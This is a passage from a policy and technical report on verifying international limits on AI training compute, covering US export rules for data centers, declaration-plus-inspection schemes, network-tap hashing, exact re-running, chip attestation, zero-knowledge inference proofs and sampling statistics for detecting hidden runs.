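Its conditions resemble those of Plan A in some respects, but the two have different purposes.

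| | Plan A whitesite | US programme of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Auditors from the rival state | US officials |
| What the operator discloses | Size of training runs and, in Kokotajlo's version, training methods | Chip inventory, customers and a description of compute use |
| Who receives it | The public | The US government |
| Limit on compute | A capability ceiling that both governments raise together | Possible thresholds for customers of concern |
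| Host state's part | Regulates its own companies | Gives assurances to the United States |
| Means of enforcement | Kill switches, and destruction of newer data centers if the deal fails | Suspension or revocation of approval |
| Status | Proposal | Published rule, rewritten after about three months |

Operators must describe in half-yearly reports how they use their compute, but the rule does not require them to report the FLOP of each run or provide measurements that would confirm the description. In six months, a campus with 100,000 chips has about 440 million chip-hours and could complete more than sixty runs of 10^25 FLOP. One of the rule's example conditions bars operators from supplying compute above a threshold, but only to particular entities and countries, so an approved American or European customer could train a model of any size.

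### From site approvals to country allocations and back

The next rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (usually called the AI Diffusion Rule), changed both the unit of approval and the role of the country. It took effect on 13 January 2025, with most duties due to apply from mid-May. According to an official notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), the rule created two kinds of authorisation, for "universal" and "national" validated end users. Companies with headquarters in the United States or a close ally could apply for the universal kind, a single approval for data centers in many countries. Companies from most other countries could apply for the national kind, country by country.

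The rule combined these approvals with country limits on advanced chips. About eighteen close allies had no cap, embargoed countries remained largely shut out, and most others could each receive up to roughly 50,000 chips through 2027, not counting those that approved companies brought in. A universal user had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. Under these limits, the Texas operator would have needed about 1.4 million equivalent chips worldwide before it could place 100,000 in Malaysia.

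This scheme was more complete than approving sites alone, because it considered both the security of a campus and the amount of compute in a country. Nobody found out how well it would work, because in May 2025, days before most of the duties would have applied, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The announcement does not by itself restore the 2024 programme, which the rule had rewritten, so the programme's earlier text is not reliable evidence of what an applicant could obtain today.

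The administration turned to individual deals. Also in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would help operate. The Emirates promised to align their national security rules with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

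Here the company, the host government and the planned campus are all part of one deal. The announcement set no limit on training. Even with the slower chips assumed earlier, 35,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over eight days.

Exporting American technology has since become a stated goal of American AI policy. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* recounts that in January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, named it as one of the administration's three priorities. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government that month adopted conditions as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identity, certify the physical security of the places where the chips went, and have an outside laboratory confirm that the chips were no more powerful than reported.

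The export rules of November 2026 rely mainly on ownership and exempt companies headquartered in the United States. The Texas operator could apparently supply its Malaysian campus without a licence, while a Malaysian company with an identical building next door would need one. It is unclear how the rules fit with the earlier programme for named data centers.

Members of Congress have proposed tracking the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they can be exported, starting within six months of enactment. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted or tampered with. A site inspector could use such a system to learn that 3,000 of the 100,000 chips had left the Malaysian campus since the last visit, but not to learn the size of the runs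 on the other 97,000.

### What the American example can support

The 2024 rule is evidence that conditions for individual sites can be written down. In it, BIS specified who would apply, which records operators would keep, how often they would report and who could visit. Most of this could carry over to a compute agreement, but the reports would need to include measured compute for each training run, supported by stronger evidence than the operator's own description.

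The programme is much weaker evidence that states would accept such inspections from one another. Operators had a reason to admit American officials because the United States controlled the chips they wanted and made consent a condition of the purchase. CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, states openly that the country that leads in deploying compute around the world gains leverage over the rules for its use. The United States has no such leverage to make its own operators accept Chinese inspectors, and the programme never included such inspections. It also excluded China, whose participation would matter most in an agreement on frontier training.

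Competition could weaken this leverage. If a Malaysian operator could buy good enough Chinese chips with fewer conditions, it might prefer them to an American approval that came with visits and half-yearly reports. CNAS wants American technology to crowd out China's, which would preserve the leverage only for the United States. An agreement between the two countries would need both suppliers to insist on the same conditions, so Plan A begins with joint control of the chip supply before turning to the sites.

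## The case for checking sites within a national declaration

Inspectors could spend a year at the Malaysian campus without learning whether Malaysia has another one. Auditors of the Malaysian government might hear about every campus, but they would have to trust its regulator about what the chips computed. Two-tier verification tries to address both problems. The state declares all its large clusters of AI chips, admits inspectors to each declared site, and accepts a separate search for clusters it left out. Malaysia would declare ten campuses and open each of them to inspectors.

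Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) present a detailed plan along these lines in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. They adapted an International Atomic Energy Agency framework and tested their findings in interviews with 18 specialists. The paper addresses the use of thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. For scale, 5,000 of the chips assumed earlier perform about 1.6×10^25 FLOP in ninety days.

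### Four claims to check

Under this plan, companies that own or use large clusters would declare both the clusters and what they did with them. A declaration of use would include the trained model, the data and the training code. These are a developer's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues want the verifier to examine them with technology that returns a verdict without revealing the contents. The verifier has four subgoals:

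1. **Declared uses are accurate.** The Malaysian operator declares a training run of 7×10^24 FLOP. The verifier checks that the chips did this work and produced this model.
2. **Declared uses have the required properties.** A company can honestly declare something that the agreement forbids and hope that nobody notices. The verifier compares the declared work with the rules.
3. **Declared clusters have no large hidden uses.** The operator may have declared one run truthfully and left out another. The verifier checks that the declared work accounts for the cluster's compute.
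4. **No large undeclared clusters exist.** These could be at a secret campus, in a locked hall on a declared one, or spread over many small places under one party's control.

If all four claims are true, no large forbidden run can have taken place. In practice, the verifier will have varying degrees of confidence in them and has to decide how much is enough.

Checking whether a training run complies with a compute limit is mostly arithmetic. The verifier calculates the FLOP from the model's design and the amount of training data, then compares the result with the limit. A rule about dangerous capabilities would need much more elaborate tests. Under a compute limit, the hard tasks are confirming that declarations are accurate and that no chip-hours are missing, and site inspectors do both. Only undeclared clusters require a search beyond the declared sites, and site inspectors would still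 handle a hidden hall on a known campus.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could cover all four subgoals without help from the others. Three layers depend on hardware:

| Layer | Accurate declarations | Required properties | No hidden uses | No undeclared clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
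| Security features inside the AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they did | Chips run the tests and sign the results | Operators cannot omit or delete a record | Chips refuse forbidden work |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic matches the declared work | Separate trusted chips run the tests | Traffic shows no other large job | Verifier tracks chips from factory to destruction |
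| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work | Separate trusted chips run the tests | Readings match the declared total | Sealed servers refuse forbidden work |

Chip tracking and sealed servers could swap places in the table, since each could complete either layer. Whether any of this hardware can prove what a chip computed is a separate technical question.

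The other three layers depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each uses one method for all four subgoals. For example, an engineer could report a false declaration, a forbidden training method, an unlisted run or a secret campus.

With several layers of verification, a violator who defeats one should still have to defeat the rest. A flaw in the chips' security features could make their signed records worthless, but it would not change a power meter's reading. Getting around one layer can also expose the violator to another. A state needs engineers to tamper with thousands of chips, and any of them might reveal it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254.

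The layers are only partly independent. The network and sensor layers seem to rely on the same kind of trusted chips to test declared models. Whistleblowing and interviews can both fail if the violator uses a small group of loyal, closely watched staff, and that group could shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Chips that block forbidden work are useful only once the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, are under control.

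The hardware layers are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could probably get around them until much more research and testing has been done. An agreement signed soon would therefore start with whistleblowers, interviews and spies. These need little preparation, but their reliability is unclear, according to the paper. States might eventually build all six layers, but it would be unwise to count on that much redundancy in an agreement's first years.

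### How other proposals divide the work

Harack and colleagues also combine intelligence gathering with checks inside data centers. States can use satellites and other intelligence to learn roughly what chip and power infrastructure other states have, without their permission. They mostly can't see from outside what the chips compute, so checking that requires the host's cooperation. One scheme in the report would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a separate data center, checked by both sides, to analyse sensitive data without exposing it. The report deliberately assumes that developers can spread training across many data centers with little loss of efficiency. If they can, checks have to reach small data centers as well as large ones.

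The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to postpone superintelligence, has published a survey of verification methods and a draft treaty. The survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), starts with self-reports. Inspectors would visit the declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. The operator would keep a register of the chips' work, and the verifier would check enough of it to show that the unchecked chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. To find undeclared compute, the verifier would track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on discovering secret buildings.

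The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues measures clusters in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip whose speed is almost exactly the 10^15 FLOP/s assumed earlier. Each state would have 120 days to gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and to register the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. States would update their registers at least every 90 days.

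The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved them in writing. A campus with 100,000 chips reaches 10^22 FLOP in about four minutes, so occasional visits would miss almost all runs of that size. This helps explain why the draft calls for continuous checks at declared sites.

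| Proposal | What parties declare or have to show | Who checks | Where checks begin | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Large clusters, and the models, data and code behind their use | A government body or a third party | Thousands of chips used for months | Little for methods based on staff, major research for the rest |
| Harack and colleagues | That computations in data centers followed the rules | Other states | Small data centers as well as large ones | A few years of serious effort, with five assumed in one estimate |
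| Scher and Thiergart | Chips, their locations and their work | International inspectors | A limit for states to agree | None for simple inspections, years of research for most other methods |
| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and runs above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors, with an international technical body | The same two numbers | 120 days for the first register |

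Harack and colleagues class rules on data center computations as unverifiable today, while Scher and colleagues consider their treaty technically sufficient if states adopted it now. Much of the difference comes from how much access each expects states to grant. Harack and colleagues look for methods that would work even where armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret purposes, and such methods need new equipment. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often replace missing technology. The draft treaty relies on such access, giving inspectors continuous access to the chips and requiring operators to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify. Both timelines may be right under their own assumptions, but the shorter one assumes more openness than either Washington or Beijing has publicly offered.

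### Whether the two checks support each other

The case for two tiers depends on each check making up for what the other misses, and to some extent each clearly does. If inspectors watch the declared campuses closely, a violator has to find chips, power and staff for another site, and all of these leave traces. The register also makes the search simpler, because under the draft treaty any cluster above the threshold outside a declared facility is itself a violation. Whoever finds one does not have to prove what it computed. Inspectors can also compare the serial numbers at declared sites with the factories' sales records. If 5,000 chips went to Malaysia and none of its ten campuses has them, the government has to explain where they are.

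However, the two tiers mostly catch different violations, so a verifier rarely gets two chances to catch the same one. Suppose a hidden run has a 90% chance of discovery at a declared campus and a 30% chance at a secret one. A violator who cares only about getting caught will choose the secret campus, so the whole system has a 30% chance of catching the run. Improving the site checks from 90% to 99% would not change that. Baker and colleagues give the general rule that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. The rule leaves out cost, and a secret campus is expensive enough that some violators might accept a greater risk of discovery at a declared one.

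Using several independent methods improves the odds of finding the secret campus in a way that better site checks cannot. If three independent methods each have a 30% chance of revealing it, the chance that all three miss it is 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so the chance of discovery is 66%. If the three methods all fail for the same reason, the chance of discovery stays at 30%.

### Violations that could pass both checks

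A violator can split a training run between a declared site and an undeclared cluster. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, states must declare clusters above 5,000 chips, and site checks have a 5% margin of error. The Malaysian campus performs about 10^26 FLOP in a month, so its operator could hide roughly 5×10^24 FLOP within the margin. An undeclared cluster of 4,900 chips elsewhere could supply another 5×10^24. Together they could complete a forbidden run in a month without either tier of checks detecting it.

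Baker and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a buffer, with each subgoal using a lower threshold than the agreement as a whole, such as half. This helps only if the threshold covers total compute over a period as long as a run might last. With a 5% margin, the Malaysian campus could by itself complete the whole run undetected in under two months. Inspectors would have to account for about 99.6% of the campus's work to keep its hidden compute below half the limit over a year. Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chips to suit agreements that can tolerate significant errors, which a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP cannot do at a campus of this size.

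The Paris developer's run, split between Malaysia and Brazil, raises a different difficulty because both parts could appear in truthful declarations from declared sites, leaving no hidden cluster to find. The verifier can discover the violation only by learning that the Brazilian work started from the Malaysian checkpoint. The accuracy subgoal should reveal this, since it requires the developer to show how the finished model was produced, but only if inspectors in Brazil can trace the checkpoint to its source. The agreement then needs a rule for adding together the compute used in both parts.

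A state could also declare a site and ask for lighter checks there. The draft treaty allows less physical access for foreign inspectors at facilities that matter to national security, with more technical monitoring instead. Armies may not accept any checks without this concession. But a search for undeclared clusters would not flag a site that is on the register, and inspectors with limited access could miss a forbidden run there. Until the technical monitoring is reliable, a government would probably find it easier to hide a run at such a site than to build a secret campus.

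Finally, a search may succeed without leading to an inspection. In the draft treaty, visits to suspected sites need the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Once the council approves a visit, the host must grant access within 24 hours, but no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

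Baker and colleagues note that verifiers can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear inspections. That inference would be harder to draw from a vetoed inspection, because the draft treaty gives each council member the right to a veto. The draft also has both countries gather their own intelligence, and it permits measures ranging from sanctions to military strikes if there is credible evidence of a serious violation. Without an inspection, a government might have to consider such measures based only on its own intelligence.

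### Consent from the state and access to the site

Two-tier verification requires cooperation from both the government and the operators. The government has to declare its clusters and allow a search for others, and the operators have to open their halls and records to inspectors. Certifying a country alone mainly requires its government's cooperation, while a willing operator might obtain a site certificate even if its government took little interest. If Brazil refuses to join, inspectors could not learn anything about the rest of the country from even a perfect inspection of the campus there.

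The proposals respond by limiting the AI hardware available to states that stay out. The draft treaty would deny AI chips to states that have not joined, unless the treaty's technical body approved the sale. Baker and colleagues mention using export controls and energy policy to concentrate the hardware in cooperative countries. Both ideas, like Plan A, require the main chip suppliers to work together.

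The burden on operators depends heavily on the threshold. A rule that starts at thousands of chips affects a limited number of large data centers. The draft treaty starts at 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, so it would cover university departments and small companies. They could keep their chips, but might have to move them to a declared facility and use them remotely.

Better measurements cost more too. Baker and colleagues think a site might need a sensor or network tap for every AI chip to keep margins of error small, which would mean 100,000 devices at the Malaysian campus. One per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. The draft treaty requires the chips to stay off if no method gives enough assurance. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s would be $3 billion of idle equipment.

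A full declaration also gives rivals a list of possible military targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. That precedent is encouraging, though those two governments already had a treaty they wanted to preserve.

Site checks add a burden, but they leave a host government with less to gain from keeping quiet about violations than national certificates do. An agreement can require both the operator and the host government to report violations they find. If Malaysia's regulator reports a hidden training run before foreign inspectors discover it, suspicion falls mainly on the company, but if the regulator stays silent about a run it should have noticed, suspicion falls on the government as well.

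States could accept these measures in stages. Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence that begins with joint statements and research on verification. The United States and China would then set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other the locations and capacities of their data centers once a year, and give notice of major training runs. Tests of site checks would come next, and binding limits only after that. The AI incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 resembles the proposed secure lines. Neither has announced that it will give the other a list of its data centers.

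## Whether a site can prove what its chips computed

Whichever kind of certificate states choose, someone has to establish what the chips at a site computed. The operator's records could show this, but they contain model weights, training data and customers' conversations, and a dishonest operator could falsify them before inspectors arrive.

Some recent designs therefore fix the records as the work is done, leave them with the operator, and let the verifier test a few of them later. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Naci Cankaya, 2026), a working draft posted to attract criticism, sets out a detailed version. It assumes two hostile states with the world's best hackers, each colluding with its own companies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference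 ICML, specifies the recording device.

### One request through a checked site

Suppose a customer in Jakarta sends a question to a chatbot that runs on the Malaysian campus. The question reaches the chips through one of a few network links. These links have to be the only way in or out, so the scheme also needs guards and inspections. Each link has a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic. The German stock exchange already uses 60 such devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp its network traffic, according to Cankaya's draft. The campus tap is deliberately simple and cannot detect where the customer's question begins or ends. It cuts the stream into groups of packets, computes a hash of each group and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

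A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, here 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same number, changing even one letter gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Once the verifier has the hash, the operator cannot change the record without being detected, because an edited version will not match the hash if the verifier asks for the record months later. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because it binds the operator to the contents without disclosing them.

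Hashing does not reliably hide very short records, because a verifier could hash every likely phrase and look for matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could identify phrases of up to about seven tokens (the word fragments that language models process) within a month. They recommend that each hash cover more text than that.

Both sides may also distrust the device. The operator may suspect that the verifier's tap sends out more than hashes. An optical splitter, which is little more than two fused glass fibres, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, and the operator can recompute the hashes to check them. The verifier may suspect that the operator hides messages in the technical fields at the front of each packet, so the device overwrites these fields with random numbers that both sides generate together and neither can choose. The design does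 not need a processor that both states trust.

The operator keeps the plaintext and a list of which hashes belong to which job. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips, together producing 200 million tokens a second, would send out 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site. The researchers made pessimistic assumptions, including a separate packet for every token, and expect that better packaging could reduce the storage by orders of magnitude.

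Some weeks later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the group that contains the Jakarta customer's question is among them. The operator has to bring the matching plaintext into a sealed environment on the campus, so that no customer data leaves the site even in encrypted form. Cankaya's draft recommends at least three small computer clusters there, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They work through the challenge as follows:

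1. Each cluster hashes the plaintext and compares the result with the hash that the verifier received at the time.
2. Each one runs the customer's question through the declared model again. The chips that do this never see the original answer, so they cannot simply copy it.
3. A small, separate device compares the new answer with the recorded one.
4. Software checks the job against the agreement, for instance whether it was training and whether the model was on an approved list.
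5. If all the clusters agree, they release a short answer in a format that both sides have fixed in advance. When nothing is wrong, it might contain only the hashes that passed.

An operator who cannot produce a plaintext that matches its hash fails the challenge outright. If the re-run gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the clusters produce different results from each other, nothing leaves the room until someone finds the cause.

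### Repeating a computation exactly

The re-run is useful only if it reproduces the original result when the site has reported its work honestly. Chips round decimal numbers at every step, so the order in which they add them affects the last digits. Thousands of processors share each sum, so that order can vary between runs, and a tiny difference can eventually change a word in the model's answer.

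If a verifier tolerated small differences, the operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token under the checks they consider. At 200 million tokens a second, this is 20 million bits a second, enough to get a one-terabyte model out of the Malaysian campus in under five days. This is by far the largest gap they expect in their device, and they treat it as the first problem for further research.

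To close this gap, Cankaya's draft proposes that the operator log everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the model's weights, the software versions, how the work was divided, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced the exact sums in software for Qwen3 4B, a small four-billion-parameter model, though the program is slow.

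A commenter on the draft objected that every part of the software would have to repeat its results exactly, that any update could break this, and that the burden would drive serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made its V4 model fully repeatable. The commenter accepted this for models that answer customers, but not for training, where every step depends on the one before.

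### Following a training run

The objection matters because a compute limit is a rule about training, whereas the trace above follows a customer's request. During a training run, data enters the site and a checkpoint leaves it, but nearly all the traffic moves among the chips inside. Monitoring that traffic means tapping the much faster internal networks, where the verifier could probably record only random samples. Cankaya suggested in the discussion that states start by checking customer requests and rely on audits of finished models until they can verify training.

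Checks on customer requests could still limit hidden training. If the Malaysian campus only serves customers, and the verifier confirms that this work used 95% of its monthly capacity, the remaining 5% is about 5×10^24 FLOP, half the limit in the example. A campus that also trains models has to show more. Suppose the Paris developer declares a training run of 7×10^24 FLOP at the campus. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this is consistent with training a 100-billion-parameter model on about 11.7 trillion tokens. The verifier needs evidence that the run did not continue for another five trillion tokens, which would bring it to about the limit.

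Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), propose a way for a developer to prove what its chips computed. Before the run, the developer commits to the training data, the starting weights and a private description of the model. During the run, the chips hash intermediate results at every step, while taps hash the traffic between servers. An auditor can then pick any step, which the developer repeats from stored weights. The developer also generates a cryptographic proof that the committed model and data produce the committed results and the traffic the taps recorded. The auditor can check this proof without seeing the model.

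Baker and colleagues estimated that proofs of this kind would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their method to add only 2–10%, because it would prove sampled steps and leave the heavy calculation to ordinary chips. Most of that increase comes from making the run repeatable, which slowed training of a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. The rest of the method is still largely a design. They list thirteen open problems and think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The method does not yet cover runs across several data centers. It also does not cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, both of which are already common at the frontier.

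The Paris developer's second campus needs another kind of check. A reader of Cankaya's draft suggested comparing hashes between sites to confirm that the data leaving one monitored campus matches the data arriving at the other. Inspectors in Brazil could then show that the work there started from the Malaysian checkpoint, provided that both taps divide the data stream at the same points. Comparing hashes would be much harder if the campuses trained the model together, because they would exchange far more data. For that case, Cankaya proposed sampling the links at random.

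Most parts of these systems have some precedent, but the complete versions exist only on paper:

| Part | What somebody has built or tested | What is only designed |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial devices at exchanges and telecommunications companies | Taps that commit to traffic for two rival states |
| Cleaning of packet headers | A research device on a reprogrammable switch, at 100 gigabits a second | A version with fixed circuits, which would be harder to tamper with |
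| Complete gateway | A simulation in Python, at 39 megabits a second | The hardware itself |
| Exact re-running | Software for a four-billion-parameter model | The same for frontier models at a practical speed |
| Sealed environment | Simple systems that analyse nuclear warheads and give inspectors a yes or no | Three independent clusters that can re-run AI work |
| Sampled proofs of training | Tests of what repeatability costs on eight chips | The full protocol |

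The simulation was about 8,000 times too slow to handle the 320 gigabits a second that a 100,000-chip site could send out under the pessimistic assumptions. Faster hardware for each task can be bought, and Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration device in months.

### Signatures from the chip itself

The chips could also sign statements about their own work, each using a secret key stored inside it. A certificate from the manufacturer lets outsiders check that a signature came from a genuine chip. To prevent the operator from replaying an old statement, the verifier sends a fresh random number, which the chip includes in the statement it signs.

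| What the chip signs | What an inspector could learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Its identity | A genuine chip with this serial number answered | Whether the site has other chips |
| Its location | A fast enough reply to a server at a known place limits how far away the chip can be | What the chip is doing there |
| Its firmware | The built-in software is an approved version | Whether the approved version has a flaw |
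| Its workload | The chip loaded a program with a certain hash | What it did at times for which the operator shows no statement |

The gap in the last row would close if the firmware kept an unbroken record that the operator could not edit. The chip could then sign the total of its own operations, and much of the traffic recording would become unnecessary. A verifier would still have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, the firmware's developers and everyone with access to the signing keys.

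Businesses often accept having to trust the chipmaker. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents tools for protecting the company's model weights and its users' data. An AI company and its customers can usually agree on a chip supplier, but the United States and China probably can't. If the Malaysian campus uses Nvidia chips, Chinese inspectors would have to trust reports from hardware made by an American company that Washington can pressure. American inspectors would have the same problem at a campus that uses Huawei chips.

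In a draft paper, Cankaya considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own. Cankaya also writes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also published weaknesses in this kind of security hardware. Chips designed specially for verification might earn more trust, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect them to take six to ten years to design, certify and install.

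Signed statements could still be a second source of evidence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let early adopters use network cards that sign their own records, because these cards work on existing clusters. The auditor's taps would replace the cards later.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed keeping chip records for later inspection. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep enough information to show inspectors which training run had produced them. Governments would also track the chip supply so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. Shavit considered cryptographic proofs but judged them too inefficient for long training runs on models with billions of parameters.

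### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Proofs for running a model have since become much faster. On 2 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at universities and the cryptography company StarkWare. FlashProve produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a verifier confirm that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the private numbers in it. Anyone can check the proof with mathematics alone, so the make of the chip does not matter. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

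With Anthropic's FlashProve prototype, the provider first commits to the model's weights, then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the commitment took 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, and that one H100 then handled about 110 tokens a second. It also reports that each proof was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

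The proofs required roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time (time on the AI chips) as normal processing of the same text. Older systems were far slower. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), VerInf needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's rate, that would take about nine seconds. A start-up called Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model but has not published its code. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company labels its benchmarks alpha results from a single H100.

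A site that proved every answer would need many times its current number of chips, but a verifier who samples answers needs few proofs. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could produce 3,000 proofs of 1,024 tokens each in less than eight hours, a trivial amount of compute for a campus with 100,000 chips.

FlashProve has more serious limits on what it can prove. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and only mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token. It also proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token, while commercial services normally use rounded decimals and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 stored answers produced with the usual arithmetic to those from the whole-number version, and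 none matched at every position. An honest operator would therefore have to change how it runs its models to pass such a test.

FlashProve also does not prove training. A training step includes a second pass through the network and a weight update, and a run repeats this an enormous number of times. The largest earlier training proof that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe covered one step of a limited form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model and took about 250 seconds. Even a perfect proof that the Jakarta customer's answer came from the declared model would not show what the neighbouring chips were doing.

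### How many records to check

Whether the verifier re-runs a record or asks for a proof of it, a surprisingly small sample can be enough. Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is false. One random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

**detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

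The Malaysian campus can perform about 10^26 FLOP in a month, so a hidden run of 10^25 takes up about 10% of its capacity. If the operator has passed this work off as something else, 29 checks have a 95% chance of finding part of it, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. Smaller runs need more checks:

| Hidden compute in the month | Share of capacity | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
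| 10^25 FLOP | 10% | 29 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1% | 299 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the total number of records. A campus ten times as large would still need more checks to catch the same 10^25 FLOP run, because the run would be only 1% of its capacity.

Slowing the hidden run helps the operator very little. If the operator spreads the 10^25 FLOP over a year, the false share falls to about 0.8%, but 29 checks a month add up to 348, which together have a 94% chance of finding the run. Repeating power readings does not improve detection in this way if their margin of error is fixed.

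These results assume that the verifier samples the chips' time, and they would be very different if it sampled the traffic instead. Suppose the hidden run produces a checkpoint of 810 gigabytes, the size that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give for a 405-billion-parameter model, and the operator sends it out once. At the traffic estimated above, the campus sends about 104 million gigabytes in a month. The checkpoint is less than a hundred-thousandth of that, so the verifier would need around 380,000 random checks of equal pieces of traffic for a 95% chance of hitting it. It is better for the verifier to check what a randomly chosen chip was doing at a randomly chosen minute. The evidence in Cankaya's draft is meant to link each piece of work to the hardware and the time, which would make that check possible.

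False alarms complicate the result. Suppose one honest record in a thousand fails its re-run because of a fault. In 3,000 checks, the verifier would expect three such failures. A hidden run using 10% of the campus would add about 300, too many to mistake for faults. A run using 0.1% would add only three, which the operator could blame on faults. A commenter on the draft warned that a patient violator might stay within this noise until the verifier learned to ignore it. The number of samples an agreement needs therefore depends on an error rate that nobody has yet measured at a working site.

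### Work that left no record

Sampling can only find hidden work that appears in the records under a false description. Suppose the operator reports 10,000 chips as idle and trains on them for 29 days, reaching 10^25 FLOP. If the checkpoint stays on the campus, no number of samples from the other 90,000 chips' work will reveal the run. To prevent this, the rules have to make the operator account for idle time as well.

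The verifier then has to account for each of the campus's 72 million monthly chip-hours, either as work it can re-run or as idle time it can test. The hidden run needs about seven million of them, so it cannot fit if the verifier has reliably accounted for more than about 90%. The operator could also make room for it by overstating how long honest work took, for instance by claiming two hours for a one-hour job. Re-running the job can show how efficiently the chips must have worked, and the verifier can compare this with the claimed time. Cankaya's draft describes such a comparison between a simulation of the hardware and its actual output, but the research behind it was still unpublished.

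Memory checks test the idle chips. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data, then requests pieces of it from unpredictable positions, with a short deadline. A server that can answer every time has no space left for a large model. It might fetch the answers from another machine, but this takes about one to two microseconds, compared with at most 0.2 microseconds from its own memory. According to Cankaya's draft, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can measure this difference between two servers. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun experiments with wiping memory.

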